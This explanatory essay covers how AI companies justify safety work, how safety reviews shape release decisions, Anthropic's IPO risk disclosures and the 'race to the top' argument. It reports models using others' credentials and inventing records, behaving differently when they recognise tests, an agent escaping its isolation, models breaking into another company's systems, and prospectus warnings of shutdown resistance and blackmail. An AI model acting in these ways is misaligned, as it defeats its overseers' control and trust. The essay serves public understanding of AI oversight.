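# How AI companies justify safety work, and whether it changes what they release

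## What safety work at an AI company is, and how its effect could be seen

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind develop large AI models and sell access to them as chatbots, coding assistants, or a service that other firms build into their own products. Each also employs people to find, reduce or judge the harms those models could cause. The harms range from giving a suicidal user bad advice, through spam and fraud, to helping someone build a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks without being asked. The teams that do this work make up a company's safety function. They test models, build protections and write rules, and they report to the executives who make the release decision, which covers whether to ship a model, when, to whom and with what restrictions.

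AI companies give investors, employees and the public various reasons for paying for safety work. To judge whether that work changes what they release, it helps to know who does what and when a safety team could change a release decision, since outsiders can't see most of what leads up to those decisions.

### The teams and what they hand over

Company charts differ and managers redraw them often, but five kinds of work recur.

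Alignment researchers study how far a model's behaviour matches what its developers and users intend. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes three sources of evidence: fixed sets of test tasks, records of how models behave in training and in real use, and AI "auditors" that look for misbehaviour by changing the task and trying again. The auditors have caught models using other people's credentials to finish a job, and inventing replacement records without telling the user. This evidence gives decision-makers an estimate of how a model misbehaves and how often. A known weakness is that a model may recognise a test and act differently in it, which can make the model look worse than it is as well as better. OpenAI found that models prone to reasoning about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests.

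Dangerous-capability testers try to find out what a model could do if nothing restrained it. OpenAI calls this work Preparedness. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is an example of a safety framework, a company's published rules linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research, and is concerned with harms on the scale of thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each area has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches High in biology if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards in place before it deploys the model. A model reaches Critical if, for instance, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI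 then needs safeguards even during development, and has committed to halt further development until it has specified them.

The testers write a Capabilities Report on whether the model has crossed a threshold, which is accompanied by a Safeguards Report on the planned protections. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that both go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, which weighs the remaining risk and recommends whether to deploy. When OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness to run this work, the duties included determining when a model needs more safeguards or restrictions on its deployment, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported.

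Misuse-safeguard engineers build protections and provide evidence of how well they withstand attacks. Many of these protections are classifiers, models that screen requests and answers for signs of misuse such as malware or weapons work. Trust-and-safety staff do much of their work after launch: they investigate abuse, warn users, close accounts, and pass on what they learn to whoever is building the next protections. Responsible-AI policy staff write the rules on what customers may use a model for, and testers use those rules as a standard. These jobs overlap. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes one Safeguards team that does all three, while the company's *Voluntary commitments* page lists a Frontier Red Team and an Alignment Science Team for research on emerging risks. Policy work led to a small product change during the 2024 US election. Anthropic and an outside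 institute tested when the company's model, Claude, might give voters outdated information, and the company then added a banner directing them to authoritative sources.

### From training to release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a model's path in three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model has to pass a safety review to move from one stage to the next. In the review, people judge the test results and the safeguards together.

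In the research stage, OpenAI trains and tests the model in isolated environments, and reviewers can intervene before any product exists. In September 2026, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the phase in which a model learns by trial and reward. Researchers also track signs of misbehaviour during a run, and these inform decisions to continue, modify or pause it.

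Internal deployment begins when employees start using the model for ordinary work. The model can then reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, so it could do much more damage. Before this step, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and how easily monitors can follow what it is doing, partly by replaying records of past coding sessions, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. For Astra, its leading model line of autumn 2026, OpenAI required an alignment evaluation before broader internal use, according to its global affairs chief, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*.

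Before releasing a model outside the company (external deployment), OpenAI runs more safety tests, brings in outside testers for its most capable models, and reviews alerts from the internal stage. It publishes the results in a "system card". After launch, it can still close accounts or restrict access.

OpenAI says its reviews can affect a model during training, before staff use it, before public release, and after release. The public might notice a review's effect only at the last two stages. Company documents differ on who has the formal power to refuse approval at each stage.

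### Why the work needs a justification

Safety work takes computing power, time and staff that a company could put into products. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said that its new monitoring system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. It also said that tighter security for its research systems had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was on hold. OpenAI later suspended training of its most capable models to work on safety and security, and said that this also put it at a competitive disadvantage, as the Greek outlet InfoCom reported in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The data scientists and engineers on a safeguards team could also be building features.

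Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, set out the economics of careful development in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), before most of these teams existed. Careful development takes more time and money than careless development, and this is the greatest disadvantage where being first to market is worth a lot. They conceded that being first isn't always so valuable, because latecomers can copy the leader and learn from its mistakes. But a careful company also gains customers who prefer safe products, keeps its reputation, and avoids lawsuits and heavy regulation. These rewards depend on buyers being able to tell a safe product from an unsafe one, which is hard with a complex model. They also don't reflect harm to people who aren't buyers. Faulty brakes endanger pedestrians as well as the driver, so a carmaker that considers only its customers will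 spend too little on brakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives an AI example: when someone uses a model to make sexual images of a person without consent, the victim suffers harm that doesn't appear in the developer's accounts.

An AI provider may spend too little on safety even when accidents harm no outsiders. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider selling to several competing firms. The provider chooses how much to spend on safety training, then bargains with each firm over an access fee. The firms add their own safety training and compete. Accidents cost the firms money, so a safer model is worth more to them, but the provider gets only part of that gain through bargaining. Suppose a dollar of safety training saves the firms $1.50 and the provider recovers half of the saving in fees. It would get back only 75 cents, so it doesn't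 spend the dollar. Tsoy finds that the provider may invest less than would maximise the whole industry's profits, even before considering the public's welfare. The model covers everyday errors such as toxic answers or unqualified legal advice, not catastrophes.

This argument is theoretical. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking. It also noted that the long-run damage to trust from a risky release might create stronger incentives for safety than short-term competition suggests. Askell and her co-authors added that the people who run companies and work at them care about more than profit. Still, the argument is strong enough to explain why safety teams have to keep justifying their work inside a business.

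### Five results of a review

A safety review can end in one of five ways, which together form the release outcome scale.

| Result | What the company does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | Does not release the model | OpenAI held back GPT‑6.1 Astra, which had not met its safety standards |
| Delayed | Releases it later than planned | OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to deploy |
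| Restricted | Releases it to fewer people or for fewer uses | OpenAI offers its life-science model Rosalind only to vetted users, as 日本時事新聞 reported |
| Modified | Changes the product before release | Anthropic found that a tool letting Claude operate a computer could help spammers, and added detection and an off-switch for suspect accounts |
| Unchanged | Releases it as planned | Up to April 2025, OpenAI had found no model of its own capable enough to pose severe risks, even without safeguards |

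Some cases are hard to classify. A model that the company holds back for more work counts as delayed if it ships eventually and as blocked if a successor replaces it, so the label can depend on when someone checks. The two-week pause delayed training, but it delayed a release only if a launch date moved as a result.

### When a change counts as the work of safety review

It's easy to record that a model came out late. It's much harder to show that a safety review made it late, because what matters is the counterfactual effect: the difference between what the company released and what it would have released without the review. Nobody gets to observe the second of those. The inference is reasonable when three things hold:

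1. The company had a launch plan before the change, so there was something to depart from.
2. A safety finding with a date on it came before the change.
3. No other cause is enough to explain the change.

A company may delay a release for many reasons other than safety work. It may be short of computing power, have an ordinary bug to fix, or be waiting for a government's approval. The last may have happened with GPT‑5.6, which OpenAI released after US officials had approved it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*.

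OpenAI's pause of September 2026 shows how the tests work. On 20 September an AI agent in training got a message out to an external chatbot through a gap in its isolation. 日本時事新聞 reported that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from that day until 1 October. The pause clearly meets the second test. On the third, a rival explanation is that OpenAI was short of computing power that month. It had stopped taking new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, as Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. But a shortage explains a freeze on subscriptions much better than it explains a pause that began on the day of an incident. The first test is harder to apply because, without a known launch date, no outsider can tell whether any product reached the public later than it otherwise would have. So the pause is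 good evidence that a safety finding stopped training, but weak evidence that it changed a release.

Anthropic's six-week delay to the initial training of new models is harder to classify, because the company's statements give a motive but no dated finding. According to InfoCom, the company said it made the decision independently of any security incident. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a spokesperson said the delay to a recent model allowed for more security.

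Even a change that passes all three tests may not have been caused by the safety team. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities, and on 18 August it announced that it had slowed down. Between those dates, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, which OpenAI denies. The Next Web, in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), noted that the order of events doesn't prove a connection, and that OpenAI had not said who made the August decision. After their own models attacked another company, executives might well have slowed down regardless of what their safety staff advised.

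The tests are deliberately strict, so they will miss real effects. A company that keeps its launch plans private fails the first test, however much its safety staff achieved.

### Decisions that leave no trace

Companies publish most of their safety test results when they release a model. OpenAI publishes its Preparedness findings with each frontier model, and Anthropic publishes its test results with each new model family. If a model is not released, outsiders learn of it only if the company announces it or somebody leaks the information. The announced cases are probably a skewed sample, since a company has more reason to publicise a pause that makes it look careful than one that makes its model look dangerous.

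Counting unreleased models doesn't solve this. Mills, citing more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that some staff want to keep future frontier models internal permanently. Some of those models may be unreleased because a safety review isn't finished. Others were never going to be products, such as the main model in the Hugging Face break-in, a research model that OpenAI had no plan to release. A model that never reaches the public may still be in use inside the company, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

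Outside assessors can see a little more than the public can. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four research organisations would work inside the company as "embedded assessors". *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) reported that Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and none could read the internal Slack. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved approaches assessors from Apollo Research, one of the four, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. For now, though, the assessors would probably miss an argument inside the company over whether to release a model.

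An unchanged release is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that US and British government testers attacked several versions of the classifiers that guard Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before the models launched, and that the weaknesses they found helped the company strengthen its defences. Someone who looked only at launch day would see none of this work. The better a team is at catching problems early, the less a final review has to change. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, has said that he wants safety work to have an "earlier and more direct role" in model and launch decisions, Engadget reported. But a company whose executives ignore their safety staff also releases its models unchanged. Telling the two apart requires knowing what the product was like before the safety team worked on it, which Anthropic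 disclosed for its computer-use tool.

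## What companies tell investors about safety

Before a company sells shares to the US public, it must file a registration statement, Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. Most of the form is a prospectus, which describes the business to buyers and lists risk factors that could harm it. Anthropic filed its S-1 publicly on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on 19 November. The filing is probably the fullest account a leading AI developer has given investors of why it pays for safety and what that might cost them.

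### How far to trust a prospectus

Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over a registration statement that contains a material falsehood or a misleading omission, and they generally don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. The State of AI, a small commentary site, applied this to Anthropic's warnings about existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity. It argued that for five years the warnings had done the company little harm and had helped set it apart from rivals, but that in a prospectus they become legal representations to prospective investors.

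That argument is weaker for warnings than for other claims. Companies can face legal penalties for hiding a danger or claiming too much, but hardly ever for warning too much. A specific warning also helps a company in court if the danger later arrives, so lawyers have good reason to list every risk they can think of. Jay Ritter, who studies public offerings at the University of Florida, noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks, so a long list is weak evidence that a company is being candid.

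Opinions are also hard to sue over. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement merely because it proves wrong, though it can still mislead if the company omits facts that undercut it. Warning investors about a risk doesn't always protect a company either. In 2021 a US appeals court let investors proceed with a suit against Alphabet, Google's parent company, because the company had warned that security failures might happen when it allegedly already knew of one.

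The SEC does not vouch for the accuracy of what companies tell investors, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice to that effect. SEC staff comment on drafts and may ask a company to say more about its risks, as The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* explains, so some of the warnings may have been added at their request. The most informative passages are probably those that are specific or that make the shares harder to sell.

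### The September draft and the October filing

News reports quote two versions of Anthropic's prospectus. The company submitted its first draft confidentially on 1 June, and in late September Reuters and other outlets saw a draft circulating among investors. According to The National Law Review, Anthropic amended its confidential draft five times before filing publicly, so by October the company may no longer have stood behind every sentence in the leaked draft.

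| Prospectus | Pages of risk factors | Total pages | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, draft seen in September 2026 | about 80 | 261 | 31% |
| Anthropic, public filing of 26 October 2026 | 93 | 335 | 28% |
| SpaceX, 2026 | about 38 | 277 | 14% |

*Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) is the source of the figures for the draft and for SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, an Associated Press story on Boston 25 News, is the source of those for the public filing. The totals aren't quite comparable, because Wang and Soni counted only the main body of each document, and other journalists put the public filing at between 318 and 400 pages. The small fall in Anthropic's share between September and October probably means nothing. The gap between Anthropic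 and SpaceX is too large for counting methods to explain, especially as SpaceX also had rockets and satellites to cover.

Still, a page count includes both AI dangers and ordinary business worries. Anthropic's 93 pages cover the chance of losing key staff, local opposition to data centres, and its reliance on a few large customers.

### What Anthropic warned of

In the public filing, Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misused it, turned it into a weapon, or let it operate with a high degree of autonomy. It also warned that models could resist being shut down, resort to blackmail to keep running, or break into other companies' systems against a user's intent. People could also use them to develop weapons or conduct cyberattacks, it said.

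Some of the warnings concern safety work itself. Anthropic increasingly uses its models to help build their successors, and it told investors that progress could move "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". CBS News reported that a flaw in one model could pass to the next and be hard to find or fix. In the September draft, Anthropic also wrote that models may recognise when it is testing them, and that this significantly limits its ability to judge their safety. Investors who read the draft were therefore warned that a model could pass a safety review and still be dangerous.

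Anthropic also conceded that regular use of its product could affect mental health, cognitive development and social behaviour in ways that "are not yet fully understood", according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. The company added that child-safety risks may be particularly acute.

Risk factors have to explain how a danger would hurt the business, and Anthropic's gave some commercial reasons for safety work. A serious incident could bring lawsuits, regulation and a loss of reputation, even if another company caused it, because an accident with any frontier model might turn the public and governments against the whole industry. Anthropic's shareholders therefore have some interest in how carefully OpenAI and xAI work, but Anthropic's own safety spending can't do much to protect them from a rival's mistake.

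Insurance might not cover the loss either. Anthropic warned that a catastrophic incident could exceed what any single insurer, and perhaps the whole insurance industry, has the capacity or expertise to cover. An uninsured company pays for accidents itself, which gives it a financial reason to prevent them, but that reason is limited because shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. If a company worth $1 trillion caused $5 trillion of damage, its owners would lose at most $1 trillion and other people would bear the remaining $4 trillion. A board that looked only at shareholders' losses would therefore spend too little on preventing the very largest accidents. The economics of careful development predicts the same gap for harm to outsiders, and the missing insurance makes it worse because no insurer demands precautions in return for cover.

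### Safety as a selling point

Anthropic also presented safety as a reason to buy the shares. In the public filing, it described its handling of AI risk as a "different approach from that of a typical company", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. It also wrote that frontier AI companies must invest in safety and alignment to spread the technology responsibly. The Associated Press observed that the company courts business customers by stressing its focus on safety.

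The boldest version of this pitch appeared in the September draft. Wang and Soni quoted Anthropic's belief that building reliable, trustworthy and secure systems is a shared responsibility and that "the market will reward it". The statement of company values on Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* makes nearly the same claim in the present tense, "and the market agrees". The investors' version is a forecast introduced by "we believe", which carries less legal risk because investors can sue. It also implies, perhaps unintentionally, that some of the reward has yet to come.

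Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, and that these same qualities are necessary to avoid disaster, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). If he is right, safety research improves the product and needs no separate justification.

The argument fits some safety work much better than the rest. A bank that gives an AI agent access to its accounts benefits directly from research that keeps the agent within its instructions. The bank gets almost nothing from a classifier that blocks strangers' questions about dangerous viruses, and it may lose a little whenever the classifier blocks a harmless question. So even if the market rewards reliability, it may not reward work aimed at preventing the catastrophes described in the risk factors.

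Anthropic also told investors that making AI safer requires building more powerful AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril*, an analysis of the draft, called this the document's central paradox, because Anthropic warned that more capable models are more likely to behave dangerously. The argument is convenient for shareholders because it makes growth part of the safety plan. It would also make a long delay harder to justify, because falling behind would count as a loss for safety.

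### Safety as a cost

Anthropic also warned shareholders in the public filing that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", The New Republic reported. It added that it might discover a model's abilities only after release, and then have to withdraw, retrain or modify the model at significant expense.

*Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) summarises the part of the filing closest to a release decision. A team at Anthropic tests each model before release for abilities that could help cyberattackers. The company then decides case by case, and its assessments may lead it to delay a release, restrict access, or keep a model from general use. These are three of the five possible results of a safety review. But by saying "may", Anthropic reserves the right to take these steps without promising to, and investors can't learn from the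 passage how often it has taken them. The passage's main legal use is to prevent shareholders from claiming later that the company hadn't disclosed the risk of delays.

Anthropic was blunter about money in the September draft, writing that the returns on its safety investments were unclear, according to Wang and Soni. It described safety efforts as "resource-intensive" and said it had to divide limited funds between computing power, expensive staff and safety. The draft gave no figure for safety spending, although Anthropic had reported earlier that month that roughly 6% of its research computing went to safety in a sample week. Unclear returns are in tension with the claim that the market "will reward" safe systems, though both can be true, since a company may expect a reward without being able to measure it. An investor couldn't use the two statements to work out what another dollar of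 safety spending would earn.

In the draft, Anthropic also explained that a delay would hurt because customers' usage, and therefore revenue, depends on new models. It called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases inherent to staying at the frontier. A safety review that holds up a model therefore also delays the sales that model would drive.

Anthropic made a much more specific addition in an amendment of 2 November, disclosing that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its counterpart to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The threshold is for AI that dramatically speeds up progress in AI. Rijo (2026) explained in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that crossing it could trigger extra safety rules. This disclosure is better evidence than a general warning about fast progress because it ties a company estimate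 to a published rule on a known date, so outsiders can later look for what Anthropic did in response. But it doesn't establish that the extra rules would hold back a product.

Anthropic's legal form gives its directors some room to accept such costs. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' financial interests against both the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A director could cite that duty to defend an expensive delay. But the duty doesn't specify how much money the board should give up, and Anthropic warned investors that it couldn't assure them it would achieve its purpose.

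Sharma, who advises standards bodies on AI, suggested that boards check whether the company could afford to delay a launch. Before approving it, they would have the finance chief model a 90-day delay and see which bills continue. Anthropic's figures allow a rough attempt. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that the company had $70.7 billion in purchase commitments and leases due in the year to September 2027, nearly all for computing. Spread evenly, that comes to about $17 billion over 90 days, roughly the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026.

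But Anthropic would still earn revenue from its existing models during the delay, and they would use much of that computing power. It also held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, before the share sale. One 90-day delay probably wouldn't threaten its survival, but a series of them might if customers moved to rivals with newer models while its expenses continued. The financial pressure on a safety review comes more from the risk of losing market position than from a shortage of cash.

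### Did Anthropic play the danger down?

Most press coverage treated the filing as surprisingly frank. Wang and Soni wrote that few companies, if any, had warned investors that their technology could cause human extinction. But Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the public S-1 at length in his newsletter thezvi, thought Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treated most alignment problems as ordinary engineering problems. In his view, the company wanted the prestige of a great mission while sounding as much like a normal business as possible. He concluded that it was playing down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

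These readings conflict less than they seem to, because the journalists were comparing Anthropic with other companies and Mowshowitz was comparing it with its own staff. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had publicly put the chance that AI kills humanity within a decade at more than 10%. The filing says that advanced systems could pose existential risks, and an investor who read only that phrase couldn't tell whether the company meant a chance of one in ten or one in a million.

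Mowshowitz's point about costs rests partly on Anthropic's plans for slowing down. In a September essay, Amodei had written that "we must slow the pace" at which AI models improve. Mowshowitz understood the S-1 to mean that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators on its own but would slow development only if the industry did so together. He also took its core business plan to be using AI to improve AI, which the company said it needed to do to keep up with rivals. This is consistent with Amodei's essay, which called for a coordinated slowdown, but it gives shareholders little reason to expect Anthropic to bear the expense of a slowdown alone.

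Anthropic has gone somewhat further than this in practice, since it delayed the initial training of new models for six weeks. There is also an innocent explanation for the gap between the prospectus and the essay. A company that promises investors it will sacrifice profit for safety risks a lawsuit if it later doesn't, so its lawyers will remove the promise whatever the executives intend. The cautious wording is therefore poor evidence that a company is unwilling to sacrifice profit, but it does mean that nobody can use the prospectus to hold Anthropic to doing so.

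### OpenAI's postponed listing

OpenAI filed confidentially for its own share sale in June 2026. Lawyers were still working on the offering in September, when Semafor journalists wondered in *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) how either company's lawyers would word the risk of ending civilisation. By the end of that month, chief executive Sam Altman had signalled that OpenAI wouldn't go ahead with the sale amid mounting safety risks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). In the same week, OpenAI held back GPT‑6.1 Astra after it did poorly in safety tests.

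If safety was the real reason, OpenAI gave up access to a great deal of money for it, at least for a time. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but the decision is hard to judge by the tests that apply to a delayed model, because a confidential filing sets no date against which to measure a delay. Anthropic (2026) described its own confidential filing as giving it "the option to go public". Other motives are also plausible. OpenAI's chief rival had overtaken it and was about to ask the same investors for tens of billions of dollars. OpenAI was also in the middle of several safety incidents, which it would have had to describe in its risk factors.

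Staying private might help OpenAI's safety staff, because a private company faces no pressure from public shareholders to meet quarterly targets. It also means OpenAI has published no S-1, so investors can't compare its account of safety costs with Anthropic's. OpenAI postponed its share sale but still released GPT‑6.2 Astra in November.

### Larger companies and their shareholders

Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta have been public for years and develop AI alongside other profitable businesses. Their warnings about AI started earlier and on a smaller scale. In its 2018 annual report, Microsoft told investors that flawed algorithms or biased data could make its AI products harmful, expose it to legal liability and damage its reputation. Alphabet warned in early 2019 that products using AI could raise ethical, technological and legal problems and hurt demand. Meta's annual report for 2023 included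 a risk factor on its AI efforts that covered harmful or inaccurate content, bias and new regulation.

In these early versions, the companies described a failure of AI safety as a reputational or legal problem, partly because of how they earn their money. Alphabet could withdraw a chatbot and still sell search advertising, whereas Anthropic has little to sell besides its models. A cautious release decision could therefore cost Alphabet less than Anthropic, though a risk factor isn't evidence of whether Alphabet ever makes one.

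The investment firm Arjuna Capital put forward shareholder proposals asking Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet to report on the risk that their generative AI would spread false information, and on what they were doing about it. The proposals received about 21% of the votes at Microsoft's meeting in December 2023, and around 17% at Meta and Alphabet in spring 2024.

Those results understate demand among ordinary investors at companies that a founder controls. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds 60.4% of the votes with 13.4% of the economic ownership, The New Republic noted, so no proposal can pass without him. Anthropic's co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, so a similar proposal there would face the same obstacle. Microsoft has no controlling founder, but about four-fifths of the votes there still did not support the proposal. Even the supporters were asking only for a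 report. They may want to know more about a risk without being willing to lose a quarter's growth to reduce it, and none of these votes tested whether they would accept that trade.

### What the buyers of Anthropic's shares paid for

On 10 November Anthropic proposed a price of $70 to $78 a share. Eight days later it set the price at $83 (Anthropic, 2026). The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed that day at $97.17, about 17% above the offer price, according to Ekonomist's *Dev halka arzın ardından gözler yapay zeka şirketinin hisselerinde*. The offering raised about $93.5 billion before costs, counting the extra shares the underwriting banks had an option to buy.

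Buyers had the chance to read 93 pages of risks, and they bought anyway. That doesn't show they were paying for safety, because they were buying a whole company, whose revenue in the latest quarter was about 12 times that of a year earlier. That growth could explain strong demand even if every buyer thought the safety work was worthless, or thought it was a cost that the growth outweighed. Shares also often rise on their first day because the banks have priced them low enough to sell easily, so the jump from $83 to $97.17 was partly a result of the banks' cautious pricing.

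The lower valuation also does not prove that the warnings deterred investors. Before the roadshow (the company's meetings with investors), reports had put Anthropic's possible value at up to $2 trillion, while the top of the first price range implied about $1.02 trillion. That fall came after the risk disclosures, but also after Anthropic had reported slower growth and an operating loss, which it attributed mainly to expensive short-term computing and a donation programme. The third-quarter revenue figure lowered prediction markets' estimate of Anthropic's value by about 4%, by Mowshowitz's reckoning.

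Analysts disagreed about whether safety disclosures should raise or lower Anthropic's share price. In The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing lifts markets but raises AI safety fears*, Serena Lim of Phillip Securities Research expected that investors might demand a higher return in the near term to compensate for misuse, cybersecurity and regulatory risks. James Ooi of Tiger Brokers thought the disclosures would help in the long run because they showed that management knew the risks. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research told the Los Angeles Times that the immediate question was how misbehaving models would affect the company's ability to grow. In his view, investors might value safety work because it protects future sales, and care much less about any part of it that customers never notice.

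A better test would come if Anthropic were publicly traded and, one day, announced only that a safety review had delayed a major model. Even then, a fall in the share price would be hard to interpret, because investors might be reacting to the lost sales or to the news that the model was dangerous.

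## The moral case made to staff and the public

Anthropic and OpenAI also have to explain to their staff and the public why people who think AI could be catastrophic are building it. The companies argue that powerful AI will arrive whatever they do, and that the world is safer if careful people are among those who build it. Revenue isn't enough to justify the work morally, since many harmful products also sell well.

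### The argument for taking part

Versions of this argument appear in OpenAI's Charter (2018) and Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a longer one in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). None of them is a formal proof, but the argument needs roughly five premises:

1. Powerful AI is coming, whether or not any one careful company builds it.
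2. How dangerous it turns out to be depends on how its developers build it.
3. A careful company at the frontier, meaning among the developers of the most capable models, can make the whole industry safer.
4. Staying at the frontier takes a great deal of money, which has to come from customers and investors.
5. The good such a company does outweighs the harm it does by adding to the competition.

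If all five hold, careful people should build frontier AI and sell it.

By 2026, several American and Chinese companies were building powerful AI, so it was hard to deny that it was coming anyway. That was much less obvious in 2018, and OpenAI and Anthropic helped make it true. Amodei also had governments in mind when he wrote, in his first essay on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers.

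Amodei rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that whether a model can help someone make a weapon depends on its safeguards, and that whether people lose control of it depends on how carefully they train and inspect it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz replies that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he argues that even a careful company will fail if nobody knows how to control an AI much smarter than its developers.

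A careful company could make the industry safer through research or by example. Anthropic's *Core Views* stressed research, arguing that safety researchers need very capable models to study because some of the worst problems may appear only in those models. OpenAI's Charter held that policy work and safety advocacy wouldn't be enough unless OpenAI was also at the cutting edge of AI. The need to study capable models is a weaker reason to run a frontier company if outside researchers can study the same models, which both companies have now promised to allow.

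The last premise has the least evidence. Amodei concedes that a leading company has more influence over its rivals but also speeds up the field. He thinks Anthropic's record supports the strategy overall, because the company has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Nobody has measured how much safety Anthropic has added or how much it has sped up the field, so readers who accept every fact in the essay could still disagree about whether the company should exist.

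### The race to the top

Amodei calls leading by example the "race to the top". He describes three ways it works. Rivals can adopt safety techniques that a careful company publishes, they can match its practices to attract talented staff, and better public information about risk can improve oversight of everyone. His main example is hiring. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do this, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

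Mowshowitz likes this but objects that candidates who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever Anthropic is proud of, so rivals may get a false idea of what candidates value. Amodei's account is also his own recollection, and he has an interest in the result. Stronger evidence would be a practice that restricted what rivals could do and that they adopted soon after Anthropic did, without pressure from a law or a government.

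Published safety frameworks are a good test of Amodei's theory. Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed with the first version of its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. This order fits the theory, but governments were also pressing companies to publish. Britain asked leading developers for their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and at a second summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon did so around the February 2025 deadline. A 2025 California law, SB 53, then made frameworks compulsory for the largest developers. Anthropic's example may explain OpenAI's quick response, but it can't explain much about the later frameworks.

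OpenAI and Google DeepMind copied much of the substance. Both named dangerous capabilities in advance, promised to test for them, and tied safeguards to the results. Other companies wrote weaker rules. Under Meta's 2025 framework, a model counted as dangerous only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model that matched a rival's dangerous one might not count. In August 2025, xAI said it would deploy a model that lied less than half the time on a public honesty test.

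Copying can also lower standards. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its own policy. He took this as a sign that the company would submit one document to comply with the law and actually follow the other.

So the frameworks support a modest version of the race to the top, in which rivals copy what job candidates, customers and journalists can see. That includes whether a company has a framework, but it is hard for them to tell whether the framework has ever held back a product.

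### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

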